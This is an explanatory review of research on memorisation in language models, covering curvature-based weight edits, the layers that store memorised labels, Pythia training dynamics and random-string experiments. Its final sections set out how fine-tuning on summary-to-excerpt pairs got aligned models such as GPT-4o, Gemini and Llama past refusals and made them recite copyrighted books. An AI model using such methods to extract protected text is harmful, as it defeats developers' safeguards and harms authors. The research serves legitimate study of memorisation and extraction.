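In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the AI interpretability company Goodfire used the curvature of the loss to look for parts of the weights used for memorised passages in general, rather than searching for one passage at a time.

A direction in weight space is a fixed combination of increases and decreases to the weights. Near the end of training, when the loss is close to a minimum, a small step of size $\epsilon$ in direction $d$ changes it by approximately:

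$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon^2\, d^{\top} H d$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and $d^{\top}Hd$ is the curvature in direction $d$. A small step raises the loss a lot if the curvature is high, but hardly changes it if the direction is flat, meaning the curvature is near zero.

Earlier research had found that memorised examples have sharp curvature, because a small change to the weights can destroy an exact memory. Merullo and colleagues argue that when the loss is averaged over many texts, the weight directions used for memorisation are instead flatter than those shared across texts. Suppose that each of 1,000 passages depends on its own direction, which has a curvature of 100 for that passage and 0 for the others. All the passages also depend on a shared direction, perhaps for grammar, with a curvature of 1. Averaged over the passages,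 each private direction has a curvature of 100/1,000 = 0.1, a tenth of the shared direction's.

The argument is weaker for heavily repeated text. If one software licence made up 1% of the sample, its private direction would have an average curvature of 1, the same as the shared direction. The passages a model has seen most often may therefore be the hardest to separate from its general abilities.

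### Splitting and editing a weight matrix

The full Hessian of an MLP matrix has a row and a column for every weight, which makes it far too large to compute. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC, which needs only two smaller matrices:

$$A = \mathbb{E}[a a^{\top}], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[g g^{\top}]$$

The vector $a$ is an input to the weight matrix, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. The researchers averaged over about 20 million tokens. The eigenvectors $v_j$ of $A$ are patterns in the input, with eigenvalues $\mu_j$ that show how strongly they occur. The eigenvectors $u_i$ of $G$ are output directions, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ that show how strongly they affect the loss. Any weight matrix $W$ can then be written as:

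$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top}, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^{\top} W v_j$$

Each term detects one input pattern and writes one output direction, and its estimated curvature is $\lambda_i\mu_j$. The edit keeps just enough of the highest-curvature terms to make up a chosen share of the total curvature, and deletes the rest.

For example, if the $\lambda$ values are 8 and 2 and the $\mu$ values are 9 and 1, the four terms have curvatures of 72, 18, 8 and 2. A threshold of 60% keeps only the first. An edit that preserves most of the curvature can therefore remove most of the terms.

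Merullo and colleagues edited layers 23, 24 and 25 of the 32 layers in OLMo 2 7B, using a threshold of 60%. In each MLP block, they changed the two matrices, out of three, that read from the residual stream. They had tried thresholds from 60% to 90% on lower, middle and upper layers, alone and in groups of up to three, and chose the setting that best balanced reducing recitation with preserving general performance.

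K-FAC does not require a list of memorised passages, but this search did, as the researchers acknowledge. The search also favours layers where an edit does little other damage, so it could pass over a low layer even if that layer stored more of the passages.

### Activation differences in OLMo

Before editing, the researchers compared how strongly memorised text and other text activated different input patterns. At the MLP input in layer 22, the half of patterns with the lowest curvature responded 23.1% more strongly on average to memorised text than to other text. The tenth with the highest curvature responded 26% more strongly to other text.

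These differences are already present in the hidden states that arrive at layer 22, so earlier layers must have produced them. They don't show that layer 22's own weights store the passages. They may not be specific to memory, since the leading patterns in $A$ are the ones common in the sample, and any unusual text should match them less well. Unmemorised web boilerplate and code would make a useful comparison.

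### Recitation falls, and arithmetic with it

Merullo and colleagues compared their edit with two others. One, BalancedSubnet, learns from a set of memorised passages which individual MLP weights to switch off. The other uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to split a weight matrix into components, without any data or curvature, and drops the smaller ones.

They tested the edits on 500 memorised passages from the training data, kept out of the search. Most of the paper gives the length of the continuations as 48 tokens, but one section gives 64. They also tested the edits on 512 memorised historical quotations, for which the model had to supply the last eight tokens.

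| Edit to OLMo 2 7B | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| Curvature, layers 23–25 | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| SVD, layer 21 | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

The quotations are the better test of whether an edit affects memorised text in general, because no method had used them. BalancedSubnet left most of them intact, whereas the curvature edit removed most of them. SVD removed almost as many without measuring curvature. The researchers suggest that its components may happen to line up with the curvature directions, which they did not test directly. In the 1B model the curvature edit had a clearer advantage, leaving 27.7% of the quotations compared with 39.6% for SVD.

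General damage may explain part of the fall, because exact recitation is easy to disrupt and the rise in perplexity means the typical probability of the true next token fell by 17%. Removing randomly chosen terms until perplexity rose by the same amount would show how much of the effect depends on curvature.

The losses on other tasks varied widely. The edited model scored 95–106% of its original result on logical reasoning, 93–99% on questions that came with a source text, 74–86% on questions it had to answer from memory, and 66–74% on mathematics. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 67.5% to 44.7%. In one problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same working as before but gave the sum of 20, 80 and 160 as 220.

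Accuracy barely changed on common facts, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% relative to the original model on the names of company chief executives. Accuracy on true-or-false logical expressions rose from 76.4% to 81.2%.

Merullo and colleagues think that arithmetic and rare facts rely on narrowly used directions, much as memorised passages do. They don't conclude that the model has memorised its sums, because a precise method of calculation could also rely on such directions. The kind of answer may matter too, since a sum requires an exact number that isn't in the prompt, while a logical expression has only two possible answers. However, BalancedSubnet raised perplexity slightly more and lowered GSM8K accuracy only to 61.0%, so a general loss of quality can't be the whole explanation.

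### A follow-up with exact curvature

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tested the idea in networks small enough for them to compute each layer's curvature matrix exactly. They trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs plus 500 images of random noise, whose random labels it could only memorise. Keeping about 45 of the highest-curvature directions in the first layer preserved nearly all the accuracy on photographs but less than 30% of the accuracy on noise images. In the last layer, accuracy on the two kinds of image recovered together, so the method could not separate them.

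They also gave 10% of the photographs wrong labels. In one of the later layers, the method separated memorised labels from general ability well when they computed curvature from only the correctly labelled images, but less well when they used the full training data. This could matter for OLMo, because the sample came from the model's training mixtures and may have included memorised passages.

Averaging may not be the only reason the edit works. Noise images contributed mainly to the low-curvature directions in the first layer, as the averaging argument predicts. Wrongly labelled photographs contributed in the same proportion to directions of every curvature, yet removing the low-curvature directions still weakened the model's memory of their labels.

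In a three-layer transformer trained on regression problems, editing the second layer's MLP weakened performance on memorised problems and improved it on new ones. Editing the attention block made both worse. Bernstein and colleagues warn that the pattern across layers may change in larger models. None of their networks had memorised prose.

Curvature can also tell us more about a whole model than about a single example. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that, in image generators, curvature with respect to the input reveals when a model has begun to memorise, but not how many copies of a particular image were in its training data. The OLMo edit is similarly limited, because it doesn't link any weight to any particular passage.

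### Wrong labels depend on different layers in different tasks

Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, studied memorised labels in text classification. They fine-tuned four 12-layer models, including Pythia 160M and GPT-Neo 125M, on 12 tasks after changing 15% of the training labels. A model might have to learn that one enthusiastic film review is negative. They then replaced some of each model's layers with the same layers from a model trained on the correct labels, and counted how many of the wrong labels it still gave.

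Replacing one layer usually reversed fewer than 15% of the memorised labels. In two tasks that Dankers and Titov examined closely, reversing almost all of them required replacing 7 to 10 of the 12 layers. Lower layers generally mattered more, especially for tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Upper layers had a larger role in topic classification and some hate-speech tasks. Models that generalised better to new examples of a task tended to memorise in higher layers.

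Dankers and Titov also checked their methods by confining memorisation of the wrong labels to two known layers. Replacing layers almost always identified one of the right ones, though it suits memories confined to whole layers. Ranking layers by gradient size was right only a little over 60% of the time, and in Pythia it barely beat chance. This is another reason to be cautious about the lower-layer gradients in GPT-Neo.

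Labels and passages may depend on different layers because they require different things from the model. A wrong label is a single choice among a few options, and it has to override the answer the model would otherwise give. When Merullo and colleagues removed low-curvature components from the first and last layers of an image classifier, memorised wrong labels fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, and correct answers for the same images recovered from 10.5% to 66.5%.

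To recite a passage, a model must make dozens of choices from its whole vocabulary, and its knowledge of language helps with many of them. The layers that hold the passage may therefore vary from token to token, as the layers that hold labels vary from task to task. The label experiments also used repeated fine-tuning on small datasets, whereas a language model is trained on a passage among billions of other tokens.

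### Does stopping a recitation locate the passage?

Weights whose removal stops a recitation don't necessarily store the passage. Suppose the lead of "Drive" over every other token is the product of two weights, $s \times g$. Training on *Harry Potter* raised $s$ from 0 to 3, while $g$ was already 1 and strengthens many confident predictions. Setting either weight to zero removes the lead, but only $s$ holds anything learned from the book. Tests on ordinary text may not distinguish the two weights, because other parts of the network may be able to compensate for the loss of $g$ when the prediction doesn't have to be exact.

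The OLMo edits show the same problem in a real model. Changing layer 21 stopped about 97% of the recitations, and so did changing layers 23 to 25 instead. Either each region stores an essential part of the passages, or at least one edit blocks the use of information stored elsewhere.

Some outputs from the edited models suggest that much of the text is still in the weights. Given "Mr. and Mrs. Dursley, of number four", the curvature-edited model wrote "Privet Drive, London", then returned to the book's wording. BalancedSubnet often made the model answer memorised prompts by repeating the word "measure", while it continued many ordinary prompts normally. The model could only do this if it still responded to memorised prompts differently from others, so the edit can't have erased every trace of them.

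Longer or shorter prompts also doubled the average recitation after the curvature edit, from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. Models recited much more text in similar tests of older unlearning methods. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have removed the memories completely and expect some to resurface.

Two of the methods that Boglioni and colleagues tested on their planted details are designed to locate information before changing it. AlphaEdit changes MLP matrices in layers chosen partly by causal tracing, and MemFlex uses gradients to choose parts of the network. Neither targeted the planted weights better than SimNPO, which had scored close to chance, even though the researchers judged each method by its most favourable scoring rule. The planted weights were scattered at random, which puts methods that edit whole matrices at a disadvantage, but their targeting was no better within the matrices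 they changed.

Adding weights to a model that lacks the memory would give stronger evidence than removing them from one that has it. Nguyen and colleagues restored old MLP weights in a one-layer model, which brought back some recall of forgotten strings. A researcher could run the same test on passages of text with Huang and colleagues' paired Pythia models, by copying one layer's weights from the model that had learned a passage into the one that hadn't. If the second model then predicted the passage's unguessable tokens better, the copied weights would have to contain information about the passage. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the copied layer might work only together with changes in other layers.

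## How training stores a passage and fine-tuning brings it back

Removing weights from a finished model can show which ones it needs to recite a passage, but not how training stored the passage there. Pythia's developers released checkpoints from throughout training, so researchers can study how the storing happens. Eichin and colleagues, who also ran the single-head test on Pythia 1B, used these checkpoints to find which parts of training lower the loss on a memorised sequence and which raise it again.

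### Dividing up a change in loss

At each training step, the optimiser moves the weights by a sum of contributions. Every sequence in the batch makes one, momentum from earlier batches makes another, and so does weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly. The effect of a contribution $\rho$ on the loss of a sequence $x$ is:

$$I_\rho(x) = -\Phi(x)^{\top}u_\rho = -\lVert \Phi(x)\rVert\,\lVert u_\rho\rVert\,\cos\big(\Phi(x),u_\rho\big)$$

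Here $u_\rho$ is the amount that the contribution subtracts from the weights, and $\Phi(x)$ is the gradient of the loss on $x$, averaged along the path from the old weights to the new ones. These effects add up exactly to the change in loss at that step.

The first length measures how sensitive the loss is to the weights, and the second measures how far the contribution moves them. The cosine is the gradient alignment, which is positive if the contribution lowers the loss and negative if it raises it. With lengths of 2 and 0.1, an alignment of 0.3 lowers the loss by 0.06, and an alignment of −0.05 raises it by 0.01. One copy of a passage would then offset six such harmful contributions. Because the product is a sum over individual weights, it can also be calculated for a single layer.

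The released checkpoints lack the optimiser's internal state, so Eichin and colleagues could not replay the original training. At each checkpoint they simulated one step on a new batch from the Pile, with the test sequences added. They left out momentum and estimated how the optimiser would scale each weight's gradient. The results therefore show the simulated effect of training on a copy of a passage at that point, rather than the effect of the real copies in the original run.

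For each of six models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Eichin and colleagues used 32 recited sequences (memorised, with more than five exact copies) and 32 recollected ones (memorised, with five or fewer). Two control groups of sequences had copy counts in the same ranges, but the finished model didn't reproduce them. Between 10% and 20% of the sequences that an earlier study had listed as memorised failed the 32-token test when the team repeated it, probably because of tiny numerical differences between computers.

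### Repeated passages and rare ones

In Pythia 1B, the loss on recited sequences diverged from the loss on controls after 256 steps. The loss on recollected sequences diverged after about 1,000 steps, less than 1% of the way through training. By step 10,000, the model ranked the true token first at more than 80% of positions in memorised sequences, almost twice the share for the controls. Exact recitation lags behind this measure because a single wrong token breaks it.

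The first difference between the groups is how well a sequence's own update aligns with its gradient. This self-alignment was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited sequences through most of training, about 0.25 for recollected ones and 0.18 for both control groups. The number of copies alone can't explain this, because the often-copied controls scored no higher than the rare ones.

It is less clear that self-alignment causes memorisation. The optimiser computes a sequence's own update by dividing each weight's gradient by the typical size of recent gradients for that weight. Without this rescaling, self-alignment would be close to 1 for every sequence. For example, if a sequence has a gradient of (1, 1) on two weights whose typical gradients are 1 and 0.1, rescaling turns it into (1, 10), and the alignment falls to 0.77. A gradient that touched only the first weight would keep its direction and score 1.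 Self-alignment therefore depends on which weights a text's gradient falls on, and these may differ between a web form and a news report. The memorised groups scored higher from the beginning of training, before the model could have memorised anything, which suggests that the score partly reflects the kind of text.

The second difference is in the effect of the other text in the batch. From about step 256, that text pushed the weights in directions that raised the loss on recited sequences, and it did so more strongly until the end of training. Weight decay also worked against recited sequences. For recollected sequences and controls, the alignment with other text stayed near zero. Eichin and colleagues conclude that training keeps overwriting the model's memory of recited text, so it takes repeated copies to restore it, while recollected text occupies directions in weight space that other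 training doesn't change. The opposition from other text was weaker in larger models, which may be why they forget less.

The account of recited text agrees with the 1B Hubble model, which lost passages it had seen only in the first quarter of its training. The account of recollected text is harder to test, because the group includes only passages that the finished model still remembered and so excludes any rare passage that other training overwrote. Near-copies may also have kept restoring the memory during the real training, and a simulated batch of about a thousand sequences would seldom include one.

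### Lower layers again

The study found that in Pythia 1B, sensitivity and self-alignment were both highest in the lower layers, and the forgetting of recited text was concentrated in layers 0 to 3 of 16. Of the types of weights, the MLPs contributed most to the self-alignment of memorised text, about twice as much as they did for the controls. For recollected text, the input embeddings contributed about as much as the MLPs.

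As with the gradients in GPT-Neo, high scores in the lower layers don't prove that those layers store the passages. The embeddings, for example, had some of the highest scores, but removing their top-scoring weights damaged control text as quickly as it damaged recitation.

Eichin and colleagues therefore left the embeddings out of their main removal test. They used influence scores from the first 2,000 training steps to select one in 5,000 of the remaining weights, and removing those weights stopped nearly all recitation in the finished model. With scores from later in training, removing one in 50,000 was enough. The smaller removals raised the loss on control text by less than 0.1, so the typical probability of the true token fell by less than 10%.

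Most of the removed weights were in attention blocks, not in the MLPs that had contributed most to self-alignment. This may be because attention supplies a signal that many recitations need, while the MLPs hold more of the individual passages. The researchers ranked the weights using the same 64 sequences they then tested. If removing those weights also stopped the model from reciting other memorised passages, that would suggest a shared mechanism, while an effect on only the original 64 would suggest that the weights are closer to storage for those passages.

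### Predicting recitation early in training

These measurements also helped predict which sequences the finished model would recite. At step 10,000, a simple classifier given only Pythia 1B's loss on each sequence correctly classified 84.4% of the 128 sequences. Adding the alignments, the sensitivity and the size of the update raised this to 90.6%, a gain of eight sequences. For Pythia 6.9B, accuracy rose from 77.3% to 88.3%, a gain of 14 sequences.

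Self-alignment added little once the classifier had the loss as an input, so it may mostly be another sign that the model already predicts the sequence well. Sensitivity to weight changes added the most early in training.

Half of the test sequences were memorised, which makes the task much easier than searching real training data. If one sequence in 100 were memorised and the classifier misclassified 9.4% of the memorised sequences and 9.4% of the rest, only about 9% of the sequences it flagged would be memorised.

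### Why use random strings?

Earlier research found that larger models memorise text faster, but Eichin and colleagues say that their results contradict this. However, they tested each model on sequences it had memorised, so the text differed between models, and the larger models had probably memorised harder sequences. Comparing models on natural language is also difficult because a larger model can predict more of a passage without having stored it, and so has less left to learn.

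Nguyen and colleagues avoided both problems by using strings of 100 random bits, which have no grammar or style to learn. A model has to guess until it has seen enough of a string to recognise it.

The experiments used models with one layer and with 12, and the most common string appeared ten times as often as the tenth most common. A string counted as memorised once the model predicted 90% of its bits correctly, with the true earlier bits supplied. This threshold is strict because even a perfect memory would score only about 90% on the rarest strings. A model needs about 20 bits to identify one of them, and it would get about half of those bits wrong.

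The amount the models could memorise grew in proportion to their number of parameters, at roughly half a bit per parameter for models with one layer and roughly one bit for models with 12 layers.

### Practice at memorising

The rarer a string was, the fewer times the models had to see it. If $k$ is a string's rank by frequency, the number of presentations it needed followed a power law:

$$n_k \propto k^{-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.7 \text{ (12 layers)}, \quad \alpha \approx 0.85 \text{ (one layer)}$$

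In a 12-layer model, the 1,000th string therefore needed about a fifth as many presentations as the 100th. The models reached the rarer strings later in training, so Nguyen and colleagues infer that memorising itself sped up. Suppose that at step $t$ a model stores $r(t) \propto t^{\beta}$ bits of whichever string it sees. The total it could have stored by step $t$ then grows as $t^{\beta+1}$, and string $k$ receives a share of that total proportional to $1/k$. The model memorises the string when its share reaches 100 bits, at a step proportional to $k^{1/(\beta+1)}$. The number of presentations up to that step must also match the power law above, which gives:

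$$\beta = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

The value of $\beta$ is about 2.3 for 12 layers and 5.7 for one, so doubling the training time makes memorising roughly 5 times as fast with 12 layers and 50 times as fast with one. The one-layer figures are very uncertain, because raising $\alpha$ from 0.85 to 0.90 would raise $\beta$ from 5.7 to 9.

Larger models memorised faster, but the exponent was the same at every size. In a small model, the number of presentations stopped falling at a fairly common string, while in a larger model it kept falling for rarer strings. The researchers don't have a formula for how this stopping point depends on model size.

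Memorising one set of strings makes a model quicker at memorising others, an effect called meta-memorisation. The best evidence comes from switching to fresh strings halfway through training. Accuracy dropped to chance, then climbed much faster than it had at the start, for both common and rare strings.

Part of this may be a general effect of training, since almost any training might leave a network easier to train than random initial weights do. A test would be to train a model first for the same number of steps on random strings that never repeat, so that it has no reason to memorise them. If it then learned a repeated set just as quickly, practice at memorising would not be the reason.

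The attention patterns suggest that the practice might consist of learning to attend to fixed positions. Many heads in a one-layer model did this however much of the string was visible, which gave the MLP a consistent representation of it. But the strings always started at the first position, so position 12 always held the string's 12th bit. A passage of prose can start anywhere in the input, so a language model would need a more flexible method.

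Nguyen and colleagues also built a simplified memory that compresses the visible part of a string, finds the best match among its stored strings and outputs the next bit. In one version, they froze the compression after the switch, and accuracy on the new strings soon matched the old level. A reusable way of identifying strings is therefore enough to produce the effect. However, this memory adds each new string to a list, so it doesn't explain how a transformer stores one in its weights in a single step.

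### The conditions for learning from one exposure

Only the largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorised some new strings after a single exposure, and it had already trained for 40,000 steps on the first set. At the fitted capacity of half a bit per parameter, this model could store 28 million bits, almost three times the 10 million in the whole set.

A language model doesn't have that much spare capacity relative to its training data, so the result doesn't conflict with the finding that Pythia memorised inserted passages only when they were repeated.

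### Fine-tuning on one author, reciting another

A model may also have stored a passage that it rarely recites. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, tried to bring out such text by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small dataset. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. Developers give such models extra training, often called alignment, to follow instructions and refuse some requests, including those for long copyrighted passages.

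The researchers cut books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarise each one at about half its length. They fine-tuned the three models to reconstruct each excerpt from its summary, then gave them summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data and sampled 100 answers to each. They tested 30 books on models fine-tuned on other books by the same author, and another 51, by 32 other authors, on models fine-tuned only on novels by Haruki Murakami.

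The main measure is coverage, the share of a book's words that fall inside a match of at least five consecutive words with any of the answers. Coverage averaged 7.4% for GPT-4o before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, coverage for individual books and models was between 2.5 and more than 15 times GPT-4o's original coverage of the same book. The ratios for Gemini and DeepSeek also use GPT-4o as the baseline, so they reflect both the effect of fine-tuning and differences between models.

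Five words are far too few to prove recall, and most of the matches were short:

| Fine-tuned on | Average coverage | In matches of 5–9 words | 10–19 | 20–49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same author | 35.2% | 89.8% | 6.7% | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Murakami only | 48.5% | 76.6% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 5.6% |

The last four columns group the covered words by length of match. Matches of 50 words or more made up only about 3% of the text in the Murakami tests and less than 1% in the others. These are averages, and books varied widely. With GPT-4o, matches of that length made up 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*. The two rows also involve different test books, so they don't show that Murakami's novels work better than an author's own.

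### How much of the coverage is recall?

In his critique of the study, Cooper accepts the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, as recall. He objects to the coverage figures, partly because the summaries supply names, events and some of the wording in the original order. The researchers discount any five-word run that also appears in the prompt, but a model could still build a matching phrase from words scattered through the prompt. In 24 of the 243 book-model pairs, coverage was between 20% and 51% even though no answer matched its excerpt for more than 20 words.

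Liu and colleagues estimated the number of chance matches by comparing books with answers that the fine-tuned models had written for unrelated books. Coverage averaged 11.1%, compared with 7.4% for GPT-4o on the right books before fine-tuning, so some of the increase after fine-tuning must come from a more novelistic style. The true coverage from chance matches is probably higher than 11.1%, because an answer about the same characters and events should share more phrases with a book than an answer about different ones. Cooper suggests repeating the procedure on books published after the models' training, which would include this effect.

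The long matches don't have this problem. Across all 81 books, the overlap between a summary and its excerpt was almost unrelated to the length of the longest match. The models also often recited a different part of the book from the one summarised. This was true of 39.9% of GPT-4o's matches longer than 20 words, and a model can't assemble a long passage from a summary of a different scene. The recited scenes tended to resemble the ones in the prompt, so similar content can apparently trigger recall. The researchers go further and say that models store text as a web of semantic associations, but the result only concerns retrieval.

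### Did alignment hide the books?

The fine-tuning data did not include the test books, so a 400-word match must come from text already in the weights. This is strong evidence that the stored text survived alignment training, but weaker evidence that alignment training had been suppressing it.

Llama 3.1 405B provided the best test because Meta released it both before and after instruction training. Coverage reached 92.0% in the original model, with matches of up to 2,680 words. It was 10.5% to 24.5% in the instruction-trained version, and fine-tuning that version on Murakami raised it to 49.7% to 80.3%. Instruction training made recitation less likely in response to these prompts.

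But the prompts asked for an excerpt "emulating the style and voice" of an author, not for the author's own words. A model that writes something new is following that instruction, and may not be suppressing memorised text. Gemini 2.5 Pro did recite most of a *Harry Potter* book when Ahmed and colleagues asked for the exact text, so its alignment training had not blocked recitation in general.

Fine-tuning could also have taught the models to recite from memory when given a summary. They had probably seen Murakami's novels in their original training, in which case reciting was an effective way to reproduce the excerpts, and they may then have done the same with other authors. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are also widely available online, worked about as well in a test on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Fine-tuning on computer-generated stories had much less effect,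 which fits this explanation because the models had never seen those stories and couldn't have recited them from memory.

The published abstract by Liu and colleagues reports "near-zero extraction" after training on computer-generated stories. By Cooper's account, GPT-4o's coverage of Atwood's novel rose from 6.3% to 19.4% after that training, but its longest match stayed at 18 words. Gemini and DeepSeek produced matches of 64 and 90 words, so some recall either returned without training on memorised books or had been available all along.

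Computer-generated stories also differ from novels in style, which could affect the comparison. Fine-tuning on recent novels that the models had never seen would separate the two explanations. If it released as much text as fine-tuning on Murakami did, practice at retrieving memorised books could not be the reason.

These experiments also can't show whether instruction training stops recall from forming or stops the model from expressing it. When a model writes a new scene from a summary, the book's next word may never rank first. Llama's weights are public, so researchers could give the model the opening words of an excerpt and check how the book's next word ranks at every layer, before and after fine-tuning.

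Fine-tuning didn't bring Llama fully back to the original model's maximum of 92.0%. Some passages may still be in the weights but need a different prompt. Others may be gone, since instruction training could overwrite them as ordinary training does in Pythia.
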